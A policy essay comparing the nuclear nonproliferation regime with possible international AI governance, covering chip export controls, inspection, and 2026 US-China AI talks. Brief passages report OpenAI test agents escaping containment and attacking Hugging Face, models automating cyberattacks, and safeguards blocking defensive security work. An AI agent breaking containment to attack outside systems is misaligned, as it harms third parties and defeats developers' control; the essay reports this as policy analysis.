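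Nuclear negotiators could set limits using a physical measurement, the share of uranium-235 in a sample. Laboratories in Tehran and Vienna will agree on that share even if their governments disagree about what the uranium is for. AI has no accepted measure of danger. In June, Anthropic and the US government had the same report from Amazon, but the government considered the result a threat to national security, while Anthropic considered it routine defensive work.

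Anthropic has since begun drafting a common scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others that would score a jailbreak on how much capability the user gains, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how little effort an attack then takes, and how easily others could find the technique. The first measure compares the user's gain with what widely available tools already provide, so the same jailbreak would score lower each time a stronger open model came out. That makes sense for deciding how urgently to respond to a new flaw, but it would be an odd way to limit dangerous capability, because uranium enriched to 90% is just as useful in a bomb when other countries also have it.

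AISI's simulated attacks are closer to a measurement. A treaty could in principle treat a model as dangerous if it completes all 32 steps of the network attack on its own. But how far a model gets depends partly on how long the testers let it work, which AISI capped at 100 million tokens per attempt. AISI also thinks its setup slightly underestimated the open models. A more skilled user might later get more out of the same model. The simulated networks also had no active defenders, so completing the attack would not show that a model could break into a well-guarded company.

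Even a perfect test of a model's abilities would not show how people will use it. When Hugging Face, a site where people share models, came under cyberattack in 2026, it turned to closed frontier models for help. Their safeguards blocked its requests, because defending a network involves many of the same requests as attacking one. The company then used GLM, a Chinese open-weight model without those restrictions. A rule that prevented attackers from getting GLM might have prevented these defenders from getting it too.

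AI Frontiers adds that a bomb's value is binary because even the oldest and crudest one transforms a country's position, while AI becomes more useful by degrees. It allows one exception, a breakthrough to superintelligence that would give the first owner a lasting lead, but considers that idea unproven. The evidence so far supports the view that no single step in AI compares with a first nuclear test.

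The NPT's central bargain depends on a line between peaceful and military use, which AI lacks. States can promise to keep their uranium out of bombs, but they cannot make an equivalent promise to train only peaceful models. Rules about inputs depend less on that line. The IAEA's threshold of 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium is a planning figure that inspectors use even though critics think it is too high. Governments could similarly use a compute threshold to decide which models to examine more closely, without claiming that every model above it is dangerous or that every model below it is safe.

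### Companies build it and everybody uses it

Until 1964 the US government owned all the fissile material in the country, even when private companies operated the plants. No government has comparable control over AI. Klyman and Piliero conclude that governments lack a monopoly on chips, talent and knowledge, and that companies have strong incentives to look for loopholes. They cite Nvidia, which repeatedly redesigned its chips to stay under American export thresholds.

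Private ownership is less of an obstacle to inspection than this suggests. IAEA inspectors already visit power stations that belong to private utilities, and inspectors under the Chemical Weapons Convention have visited private chemical plants since 1997. In both cases the state signs the treaty and makes its companies comply. Klyman and Piliero recommend the Outer Space Treaty as a model partly because it holds countries responsible for what their companies do. Events in June also showed how quickly a private company will obey an order from its own government.

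The more serious difficulty is that more people lose something when a government restricts AI than when it restricts nuclear technology. AI Frontiers points out that nuclear power supplies less than 10% of the world's energy, whereas AI has uses in almost every industry. According to ITmedia, Chinese models handled 4.5% of the text that businesses processed through OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI models, at the start of 2025, and 63% in the first week of July 2026. OpenRouter is only one marketplace, and that week came just after the suspension of Fable, so the 63% may overstate how widely businesses use Chinese models. It still suggests that many companies already depend on models a government might want to restrict.

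Companies also resist controls on AI. In late July, the White House hinted at banning American companies from using Chinese models, after accusing Chinese developers of distillation. Nvidia's chief executive published a letter against restrictions on open models, and 235 companies, including Google and OpenAI, had signed it by the end of the week. No proposal to restrict centrifuge exports has drawn opposition from that many companies in a week.

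Private companies also influence what governments know. Amazon, whose report set off the June order, invests in Anthropic and develops its own models. Rasser objects that one company's unchecked claim decided what happened to another company's product, though he does not accuse Amazon of bad faith. He also mentions a public quarrel between Anthropic and the Pentagon earlier in the year, which made it reasonable to suspect retaliation. He wants Congress to create an agency to review security claims about any developer's models and choose a proportionate remedy. Reddie sees a related problem after release, when governments rely on companies to monitor users, judge their intentions and stop misuse, even though those companies profit from having more users.

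Private leadership of AI development leaves most of the inspection system intact. It weakens export restraint more, which nuclear suppliers can maintain because they have few customers and rarely have to refuse one.

### Twelve years to the first inspectorate

The nuclear regime took decades to build. The IAEA opened 12 years after Hiroshima, the NPT took effect after 25, and the IAEA's board approved the Additional Protocol after 52. ChatGPT had been public for four years in November 2026. Four years after Hiroshima, the American plan for international control had failed and the Soviet Union had tested a bomb.

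AI is getting cheaper to use as well as to train. *The Open-Weight Paradox* cites a Stanford estimate that the price of running a model at the level of the original ChatGPT fell more than 280-fold between November 2022 and October 2024, or about 19-fold a year. If an AI regime took 12 years to open its first office, the technology it had to govern would be different by then.

Röhrlich's history gives some grounds for patience. The founders of the nuclear order were as uncertain about the future of their technology as policymakers are about AI today, and several doubted they could stop the bomb from spreading at all. They built institutions anyway and improved them later. But delay had consequences even then, because five states had tested bombs before the NPT opened for signature, and the treaty had to accept them as nuclear powers.

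AI governance would struggle most to copy nonproliferation's practice of repairing rules after a failure. The Additional Protocol came six years after inspectors discovered Iraq's secret nuclear programme. In that time, only a handful of governments had the money and engineers to repeat what Iraq had done. Six years is more than ten times the current lag between closed and open AI models. The Chatham House commentary *The nuclear governance model won't work for AI* (Afina and Lewis, 2023) suggests learning from the International Telecommunication Union, which revises its radio rules at world conferences every three or four years. That is also too slow for rules about particular models.

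Speed alone does not rule out a treaty, however. Governments could agree on the slow-moving parts, such as who may inspect a chip factory, and let a technical body adjust the numerical limits. National governments can act faster still when they already have the legal power. In June, the Commerce Department took about a day to impose an export control on Anthropic. The order gave no details of the danger, according to Anthropic, and it took 18 days of negotiation to undo. Gold (2026), in *White House lifts export control on Anthropic*, concludes that the episode exposed the lack of a consistent framework. In June, the White House also asked OpenAI to limit the launch of GPT-5.6 to government-approved partners. OpenAI agreed, but said that this should not become the normal procedure.

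AI develops too quickly for governments to follow the nuclear timetable and wait for a disaster to show which rules are missing. They can still use the same methods of inspection and export control if they prepare them in advance.

### Has anything played the part of Hiroshima?

Afina and Lewis make the best-known case that AI lacks a shared sense of danger. Hiroshima and Nagasaki showed what nuclear weapons do, and deep fear of nuclear war was a key motive for founding the IAEA and negotiating the NPT. In June 2023, they wrote that there was "no hard scientific evidence of an existential and catastrophic risk" from AI. They thought hypothetical catastrophes were drawing attention away from harms already happening, especially to minorities and people in poorer countries. They preferred an approach like the US Food and Drug Administration's, with staged releases, audits and risk assessments.

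They treat disputed claims about nuclear weapons as settled. They write that fewer than 100 nuclear weapons would destroy the conditions for human habitation, but the best-known studies of a war with about 100 Hiroshima-sized bombs predict widespread famine rather than the end of human life. Röhrlich also considers it too simple to say that the shock of 1945 convinced leaders to stop the spread of the bomb. The Soviet Union, Britain, France and China all built their own bombs after seeing what happened to Hiroshima.

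The evidence on AI has changed since 2023, mainly for cyberattacks. AISI reports that two closed models released in April 2026, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, made some of the largest jumps in hacking ability since it began testing, and that the results prompted international warnings. Epoch AI reports that in October the open model GLM 5.3 turned published fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users had received the updates, for about $1,000 each. The attack on Hugging Face in July came from OpenAI's test agents.

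These incidents show that serious AI-assisted hacking is real and that developers don't always keep their agents contained. They don't show whether AI could kill people on the scale of a nuclear war. An agent that breaks into a website is some evidence about loss of control, but the argument from there to human extinction still depends on claims about future systems. The evidence on biological weapons is also weaker than the evidence on hacking. ITmedia reports the view that building biological or nuclear weapons is much harder in practice than attacking software.

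Governments and companies were no closer to agreement after the summer. Advocates of tighter controls and advocates of open models can both cite the attack on Hugging Face, which OpenAI agents carried out and an open Chinese model helped to defend against. Anthropic has consistently warned that open-weight models lack safeguards against misuse, while the companies that signed the July letter were more worried about restrictions. The White House treated Fable as a security risk in June, but its main complaint about Chinese models in July was that their makers had copied American ones.

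Without a common view of the danger, governments have less reason to accept the most intrusive parts of the nuclear model, such as foreign inspectors with access to secret work. Some agreements are still possible. In the 1960s, the United States and the Soviet Union held very different views of nuclear weapons, and each thought its own arsenal was justified, but they drafted most of the NPT together because neither wanted West Germany, or anyone else, to get the bomb.

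## Would states accept such a regime for AI?

In 1968 the United States and the Soviet Union were asking more than a hundred countries to renounce nuclear weapons, which both powers meant to keep. They had to offer something in return, and the result was the NPT.

### What the treaty gave each side

| Article | Obligation | Who has it |
|---|---|---|
| I | Not to hand over nuclear weapons or help other countries make them | The five nuclear-weapon states |
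| II | Not to receive, make or otherwise acquire nuclear weapons | Everyone else |
| III | To accept IAEA safeguards on all nuclear material in peaceful activities | Everyone else |
| III | To export nuclear material and special equipment only under safeguards | All members |
| IV | To respect each member's right to peaceful nuclear technology and exchange it as fully as possible | All members |
| VI | To negotiate in good faith on ending the arms race and on disarmament | All members |

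Article IX of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty defines a nuclear-weapon state as one that exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967. China qualified because it had tested its first bomb in October 1964. India, which tested in 1974, could join only by giving up its weapons.

The treaty's articles on renunciation and inspection are much more exact than the ones that reward members for signing. Anyone can check whether a country has a safeguards agreement in force, but it is hard to prove that a supplier has shared its technology less "fully" than possible, or that a superpower has negotiated in bad faith. Article V promised members cheap nuclear explosions for digging canals and mines, but no member ever received one.

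Most countries signed anyway, partly because the treaty also bound their neighbours. A government with no plans for a bomb gave up little and got inspectors in the country next door. Countries that could have built a bomb took longer. West Germany ratified in 1975 and Japan in 1976. Both had worried that inspections would expose industrial secrets while American companies escaped them. President Johnson had tried to reassure them in 1967 by offering to put American civilian facilities under safeguards too.

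The superpowers wanted the treaty because each new nuclear power would make them less secure. After China's test, a US government committee led by Roswell Gilpatric, a former deputy defence secretary, urged President Johnson in early 1965 to work much harder to prevent further spread. Moscow worried most about West Germany. At the time, Washington was planning a fleet of nuclear-armed ships with mixed crews from NATO countries, which would have given West Germans a part in handling the missiles. The two governments could agree on Article I only after the United States had let that plan lapse.

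Other countries then negotiated better terms. The superpowers' joint draft of August 1967 mentioned disarmament only in its preamble and set no end date for the treaty. By the next January, the draft included Article VI, on disarmament, and an initial term of 25 years. Countries such as India, Sweden and Italy could bargain because several of them could have built a bomb without anyone's permission, so the superpowers wanted their signatures.

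### Why the Baruch Plan had failed

The Baruch Plan of 1946 would have required far more of the leading power. Bernard Baruch, whom President Truman had appointed to the UN's atomic energy commission, kept the main idea of Barnard and colleagues, that an international authority should own or manage every dangerous plant. He added penalties for violators and insisted that no permanent member of the Security Council be able to veto them.

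The dispute was largely about who would go first. Under Baruch's plan, the United States would stop making bombs and dispose of its stock, about nine at the time, only after the control system was working. The Soviet Union would have had to let foreigners survey its uranium and run its plants while the Americans were still armed. Five days after Baruch presented the plan, the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the reverse order. States would ban the bomb and destroy existing ones within three months, then discuss controls, and the veto would stay. The Soviet Union was already working on a bomb, and under Gromyko's proposal the United States would have lost its monopoly before anyone could check for such work.

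In December 1946 the UN Atomic Energy Commission approved the American plan for international control of atomic energy by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. The plan could not work without Soviet participation, so this approval was not enough to put it into effect. Stalin might have rejected any plan that opened his country to inspectors, however it was worded. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which governments did accept 22 years later, let both superpowers keep their weapons and gave inspectors no right to visit their military plants.

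### Three offers for AI

*Chips for Peace* (O'Keefe, 2024), a Lawfare article, borrows from Eisenhower's Atoms for Peace. It proposes that the United States and its allies form a group whose members commit to regulating their own frontier AI developers, sharing the benefits of safe systems with countries that would otherwise miss out, and using export controls on chips and cloud computing to keep outsiders from undercutting the group.

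This is the closest of the three to Article IV because it offers benefits, and it would probably have the same weakness, since "benefits" are hard to define or enforce. The offer also has to compete with free models. A country that wants AI for its hospitals or tax office can already download an open-weight model a few months behind the best closed ones.

*Lessons for AI Governance from Atoms for Peace*, which Hatz co-wrote, finds that the nuclear precedent had mixed results. Eisenhower's programme helped create the IAEA, but it also sped up the spread of the bomb in some cases and deepened Cold War divisions. Repeating it for AI would be harder, since nobody can yet reliably verify that an advanced model is safe. The leading countries also have strong reasons to rush, which makes it hard for them to credibly promise to put safety first.

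The Secure Chips Agreement that Belfield proposes in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* makes a more definite offer, giving any country with certified regulation access to the newest chips in large numbers. A country that improves its regulation can apply again. The agreement would leave nearly all electronics unrestricted, because only about one in 400,000 chips is a data-centre AI chip.

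Belfield models his proposal on Article III of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, but that article requires safeguards only on the exported material, whereas he would first judge whether the country as a whole regulates AI well enough. That would also be harder to judge, because an agency can weigh uranium but has no accepted way to assess a country's AI regulation.

Belfield's proposal needs only five participants to start: the United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea, which control the hardest steps in making chips. He expects them to join partly because they wouldn't want a "compute haven", the AI version of a tax haven, to undercut their own rules. He concedes that critics could call the agreement as unfair as the NPT, that large buyers such as Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates might resent it, and that China might see it as hostile. His answer to the last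 objection is that the agreement would at least give China a way to qualify. That answer is weaker now than when he wrote it in 2024, because China can now buy some advanced chips with a licence and no inspections.

Hendrycks and colleagues offer countries no such exchange and rely instead on self-interest, since no government wants terrorists to have AI that can design a biological weapon. Governments would track high-end chips, stop smuggling, protect model weights from theft and push AI companies to block malicious users, much as DNA suppliers screen orders for dangerous sequences. This self-interest can bring rivals together without a subsidy or certificate. But the small pariah states on the plan's list of "rogue actors" have no way to get off it.

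The same strategy gives other countries a reason to resist. It predicts that a nation's power may come to depend on how many AI chips it has, and it advises the United States to make more of them at home. A government that believes the prediction will be reluctant to depend on a foreign supplier's permission to get chips, and a rich one may try to make its own. Each country that succeeds would add another supplier to the market.

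| | What a member promises | What it gets | What happens to outsiders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips for Peace | To regulate its developers, share benefits and help enforce export controls | Chips, and a share of the benefits | No chips or cloud access that would let them undercut members |
| Secure Chips Agreement | Certified regulation, and tracking of its chips | The newest chips in large numbers | No large purchases of the newest chips |
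| Hendrycks and colleagues | To track chips, protect weights and block malicious users | More safety from terrorists | Rogue actors get no chips, and rival great powers face deterrence |

### The choice of a country without chip makers

Suppose a country that makes no advanced chips wants to build a large data centre and that, with the newest chips, the project would be worth $2 billion more to the country than it costs. Joining an agreement like Belfield's would require the country to pay for a regulator, put up with delays and let foreigners see things it would prefer to keep private. Suppose the government would pay $500 million to avoid all this. Both figures are invented to illustrate the decision.

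If V is the value of the project, c the cost of oversight, and q the share of V that the country can get without joining, it gains by joining as long as

V − c > q × V, which is the same as q < 1 − c/V.

With these figures the dividing line is 75%:

| What the country can get outside the agreement | Value if it stays out | Value if it joins | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | $0 | $1.5 billion | Join |
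| Smuggled or rented chips, worth a quarter as much | $0.5 billion | $1.5 billion | Join |
| A second supplier's chips, worth half as much | $1 billion | $1.5 billion | Join |
| A second supplier's chips, worth 80% as much | $1.6 billion | $1.5 billion | Stay out |

A second supplier could therefore break the agreement without matching Nvidia, as long as the remaining difference is worth less to the buyer than avoiding inspections. The agreement's members could respond by making oversight cheaper. If it cost the country $200 million instead of $500 million, the dividing line would rise to 90%. But cheaper oversight might also be weaker, and two suppliers competing for customers would each be tempted to require less of it.

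Nuclear suppliers faced this problem in the 1970s, when France agreed to sell Pakistan a reprocessing plant. France backed out in 1978 under American pressure, but the suppliers' lasting solution was to bring every major supplier, including the Soviet Union, into the Nuclear Suppliers Group. A similar solution for AI would have to include China.

For now, China could not supply many customers. Huawei's best chip in 2025 was about a third as fast as an Nvidia B200. Washington authorised 35,000 top chips for G42 of the United Arab Emirates. If each was as fast as a B200, G42 would have needed about 100,000 of Huawei's chips to match them. That is half of what the American official Jeffrey Kessler said Huawei could make that year, and Chinese companies wanted those chips too. In November 2026 the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said Chinese chipmakers were "probably many years behind",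 according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, but he had a reason to say so because he was defending American export policy at the time.

The Gulf deals also show another way countries could avoid an international agreement. G42 and the Saudi company Humain got their chips by accepting conditions from the United States alone. If the United States keeps selling chips this way, a country has no reason to accept international inspectors as well. An international regime would therefore require the United States to stop offering these easier terms.

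The disadvantage of staying out grows each year, because chips go out of date. This also makes joining riskier, since a member that has come to depend on imported chips would suffer quickly if its supplier changed the rules. The IAEA has partly addressed this risk for nuclear customers by keeping a reserve of low-enriched uranium in Kazakhstan since 2019 for members whose supplier cuts them off. Stockpiled AI chips would be nearly obsolete within a few years, so an AI agency would do better to reserve computing time in data centres in several countries.

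Chips may be a weak incentive for China itself. Bessent said Chinese companies were ordering few H200s, even though they could buy them with a licence, because China was building its own chip industry. A government that hesitates to let its companies depend on American chips is unlikely to accept inspectors to get more of them. But the H200 is no longer Nvidia's best chip, and China might give up more for the newest ones.

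### What would bind the leaders?

Most of the companies whose models cause concern are American, and their Chinese rivals are not far behind, so getting every country without chips to join would not be enough. The NPT is little help as a model here, because it left the largest arsenals almost untouched.

Smaller countries also have less to bargain with than they had in the 1960s, when Sweden or India could threaten to build its own bomb. Most countries today can't train a frontier model without imported chips, so the United States can deny them the means without a treaty. The exceptions are countries that make the chips or the machines used to produce them, such as Taiwan and the Netherlands. They could in theory refuse to supply American companies as well as Chinese ones, which would give them more influence over the leading power than any non-nuclear state has had. But the United States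 has leverage over both, since Taiwan depends on American weapons and Dutch lithography machines contain American parts.

Under Belfield's proposal, the agency would certify American regulation too, though an agency made up of US allies would find it hard to refuse. He also proposes combining the largest training runs in a public-private project led by the United States and its allies, which would reduce the number of competitors and could make the leaders easier to supervise. China would remain outside until a final stage of agreements with adversaries. It would have even less reason to trust the project than the Soviet Union had to trust Baruch, who at least proposed an authority Moscow could join.

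Hendrycks and colleagues hope to deter the great powers with the threat of sabotage, which could range from cyberattacks that spoil a training run to missile strikes on data centres. They think this deterrence is already emerging. To keep it stable, states would build data centres far from cities, allow some view into them and tell each other in advance how they would escalate. This requires no treaty, which is an advantage when governments can't agree on one. However, sabotage may make a programme harder to monitor. The attacks on Iran destroyed enrichment plants, but inspectors then lost track of the uranium. If a strike on a data centre led a country to hide its next one, its rivals would know less about its AI programme than before.

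The other precedent is arms control between the superpowers, which took much longer. Their first limits on long-range missiles came in 1972, 26 years after the Baruch Plan. Belfield notes that Moscow still objected to inspectors on its territory, so each side checked the other with satellites and intelligence. The Soviet Union could keep more launchers for land-based missiles than the United States (1,618 to 1,054), partly because American missiles were beginning to carry several warheads each.

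An AI agreement would have to deal with an even larger gap, since the United States has about five times China's AI supercomputer performance. A freeze at present levels would preserve the American lead, so China would have little reason to sign. An equal limit at China's present level would require the United States to switch off about four-fifths of its capacity.

Both countries would find it easier to accept a limit on the size of individual training runs. Each country could use its remaining chips to run existing models, and American companies could keep earning money from theirs. The "hardwired pause" proposed in October uses this approach.

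Hatz and her co-author suggest another option, "if-then commitments". A developer may continue until a test shows that its model has a capability that everyone agreed beforehand would be dangerous. It must then take certain precautions or stop. The rule would apply to the leaders first, because their models would reach each limit first, but it would not restrict them on the day they sign. However, the commitments only work if both governments accept the tests, and in June 2026 Anthropic and the US government could not agree on how serious one jailbreak was.

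### What governments agreed in 2026

The United States and China have begun talks on AI. Tsinghua CISS's *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S* (2026) records that Presidents Trump and Xi agreed in Beijing in May to start an intergovernmental dialogue on AI. Officials from both countries discussed AI during trade consultations in September, according to China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026). After the two presidents met in Washington later that month, the White House announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", using Trump's preferred name for AI. The dialogue was to meet by November, according to Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026).

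It is unclear whether the US and China exchanged methods for testing AI models before release. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) quotes Bessent as saying, ahead of the presidents' November meeting in Shenzhen, that the meeting would advance the dialogue and that he expected such an exchange. The two sides had also agreed to set up a direct channel for warning each other of serious AI incidents. The presidents met for an hour on 19 November and discussed AI. Press reports of the summit describe what they agreed but mention no separate session at which officials compared testing methods, though one may have taken place in private.

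The summit's main result on AI, according to Bessent, was an agreement between the two presidents that no major military operation should begin without a human involved. The Chinese government's news agency, quoted in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026), gave a broader and vaguer version, in which Xi told Trump that the two countries should prevent security risks and keep AI under human control. The new promise covers more than the 2024 agreement between President Biden and Xi that humans should control decisions to use nuclear weapons, but nobody has announced a way to check compliance.

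Two experts had warned that each side could interpret such wording differently. Their essay, Brookings' *Advancing human control of military AI*, gives an American and a Chinese view of what the two countries should do, and the Straits Times' *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks* describes their proposals. Melanie Sisson of Brookings wants only humans to be able to start an AI-enabled cyberattack on the other country's nuclear command systems or strategic infrastructure. Tianjiao Jiang of Fudan University wants a shared definition of "meaningful human control", so that the two governments can't use the same phrase to justify different levels of autonomy. He also proposes a military hotline for AI incidents, in case one country's automated defences set off a response from the other's.

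These are sensible precautions against an accidental war, but they have little in common with the IAEA's work, despite the headline's reference to "nuclear-style safeguards". Neither proposal involves counting chips or inspecting data centres. Calls on the hotline might also go unanswered. Carla Freeman of Johns Hopkins University points out that Chinese officials did not answer American calls on the existing military line during the spy-balloon incident of 2023.

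Competition continued alongside the talks. On 16 November, three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese companies rent in other countries. Bessent saw no conflict between the talks and the restrictions, and said American companies needed to keep their lead. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* quotes the consultant George Chen, who thinks progress is much easier on farm trade than on AI or chip controls. The presidents expected to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in December.

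Other governments want more, as 20 countries and the European Union made clear in a joint statement released on 21 September by the office of Finland's president, Alexander Stubb. The signatories include Germany, Canada, Kenya and Singapore. According to The Indian Express' *Donald Trump is trying to rename AI*, they want developers to test systems before release and admit independent evaluators, governments to agree on common safety standards, and UN members to consider a new international institution. They also warned that oversight must not widen the gap between countries in access to AI, which is close to the concern behind Article IV.

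The United States, China and India did not sign. The NPT could not take effect until the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain and 40 other countries had ratified it, and an inspection treaty for AI would need the leading AI powers just as much. The 20 countries could still prepare for one by agreeing on tests and training inspectors at home. The Indian Express column calls for a few binding rules from the start and warns against following the UN's work on cybersecurity. Experts first met on that subject in 2004 and had produced 11 norms by 2015, all of which are still voluntary.

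Trump told the UN the next day that he would not stifle the technology. On 29 September he and the heads of six American technology companies signed a voluntary accord on internal controls, outside auditors and oversight by company boards, as the Associated Press reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). The accord at least involves the leaders in AI, but foreign governments have no part in the audits, so it gives China no evidence of what American companies are doing and no reason to open its own companies to inspection.

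It isn't clear who would negotiate anything more ambitious. China's foreign ministry handles AI in its arms control department, alongside nuclear weapons, while in Washington several agencies share the subject. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* argues that neither government yet has a single institution that can test models, has authority over national security, and understands industrial policy. Governments can fix that more easily than mistrust, and nuclear diplomats needed years to build the same mix of skills.

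Washington and Moscow also started with a communication channel. They set up their hotline in June 1963, eight months after the Cuban missile crisis, and the NPT opened for signature five years later. They moved from the hotline to the treaty because they shared an interest in keeping the bomb from spreading to more countries. The closest equivalent for the United States and China is probably a shared interest in keeping dangerous AI from terrorists, which Hendrycks and colleagues describe. To act on that interest, both countries would have to track chips and guard model weights, but the incident channel doesn't require either government to show the other that it is doing so.
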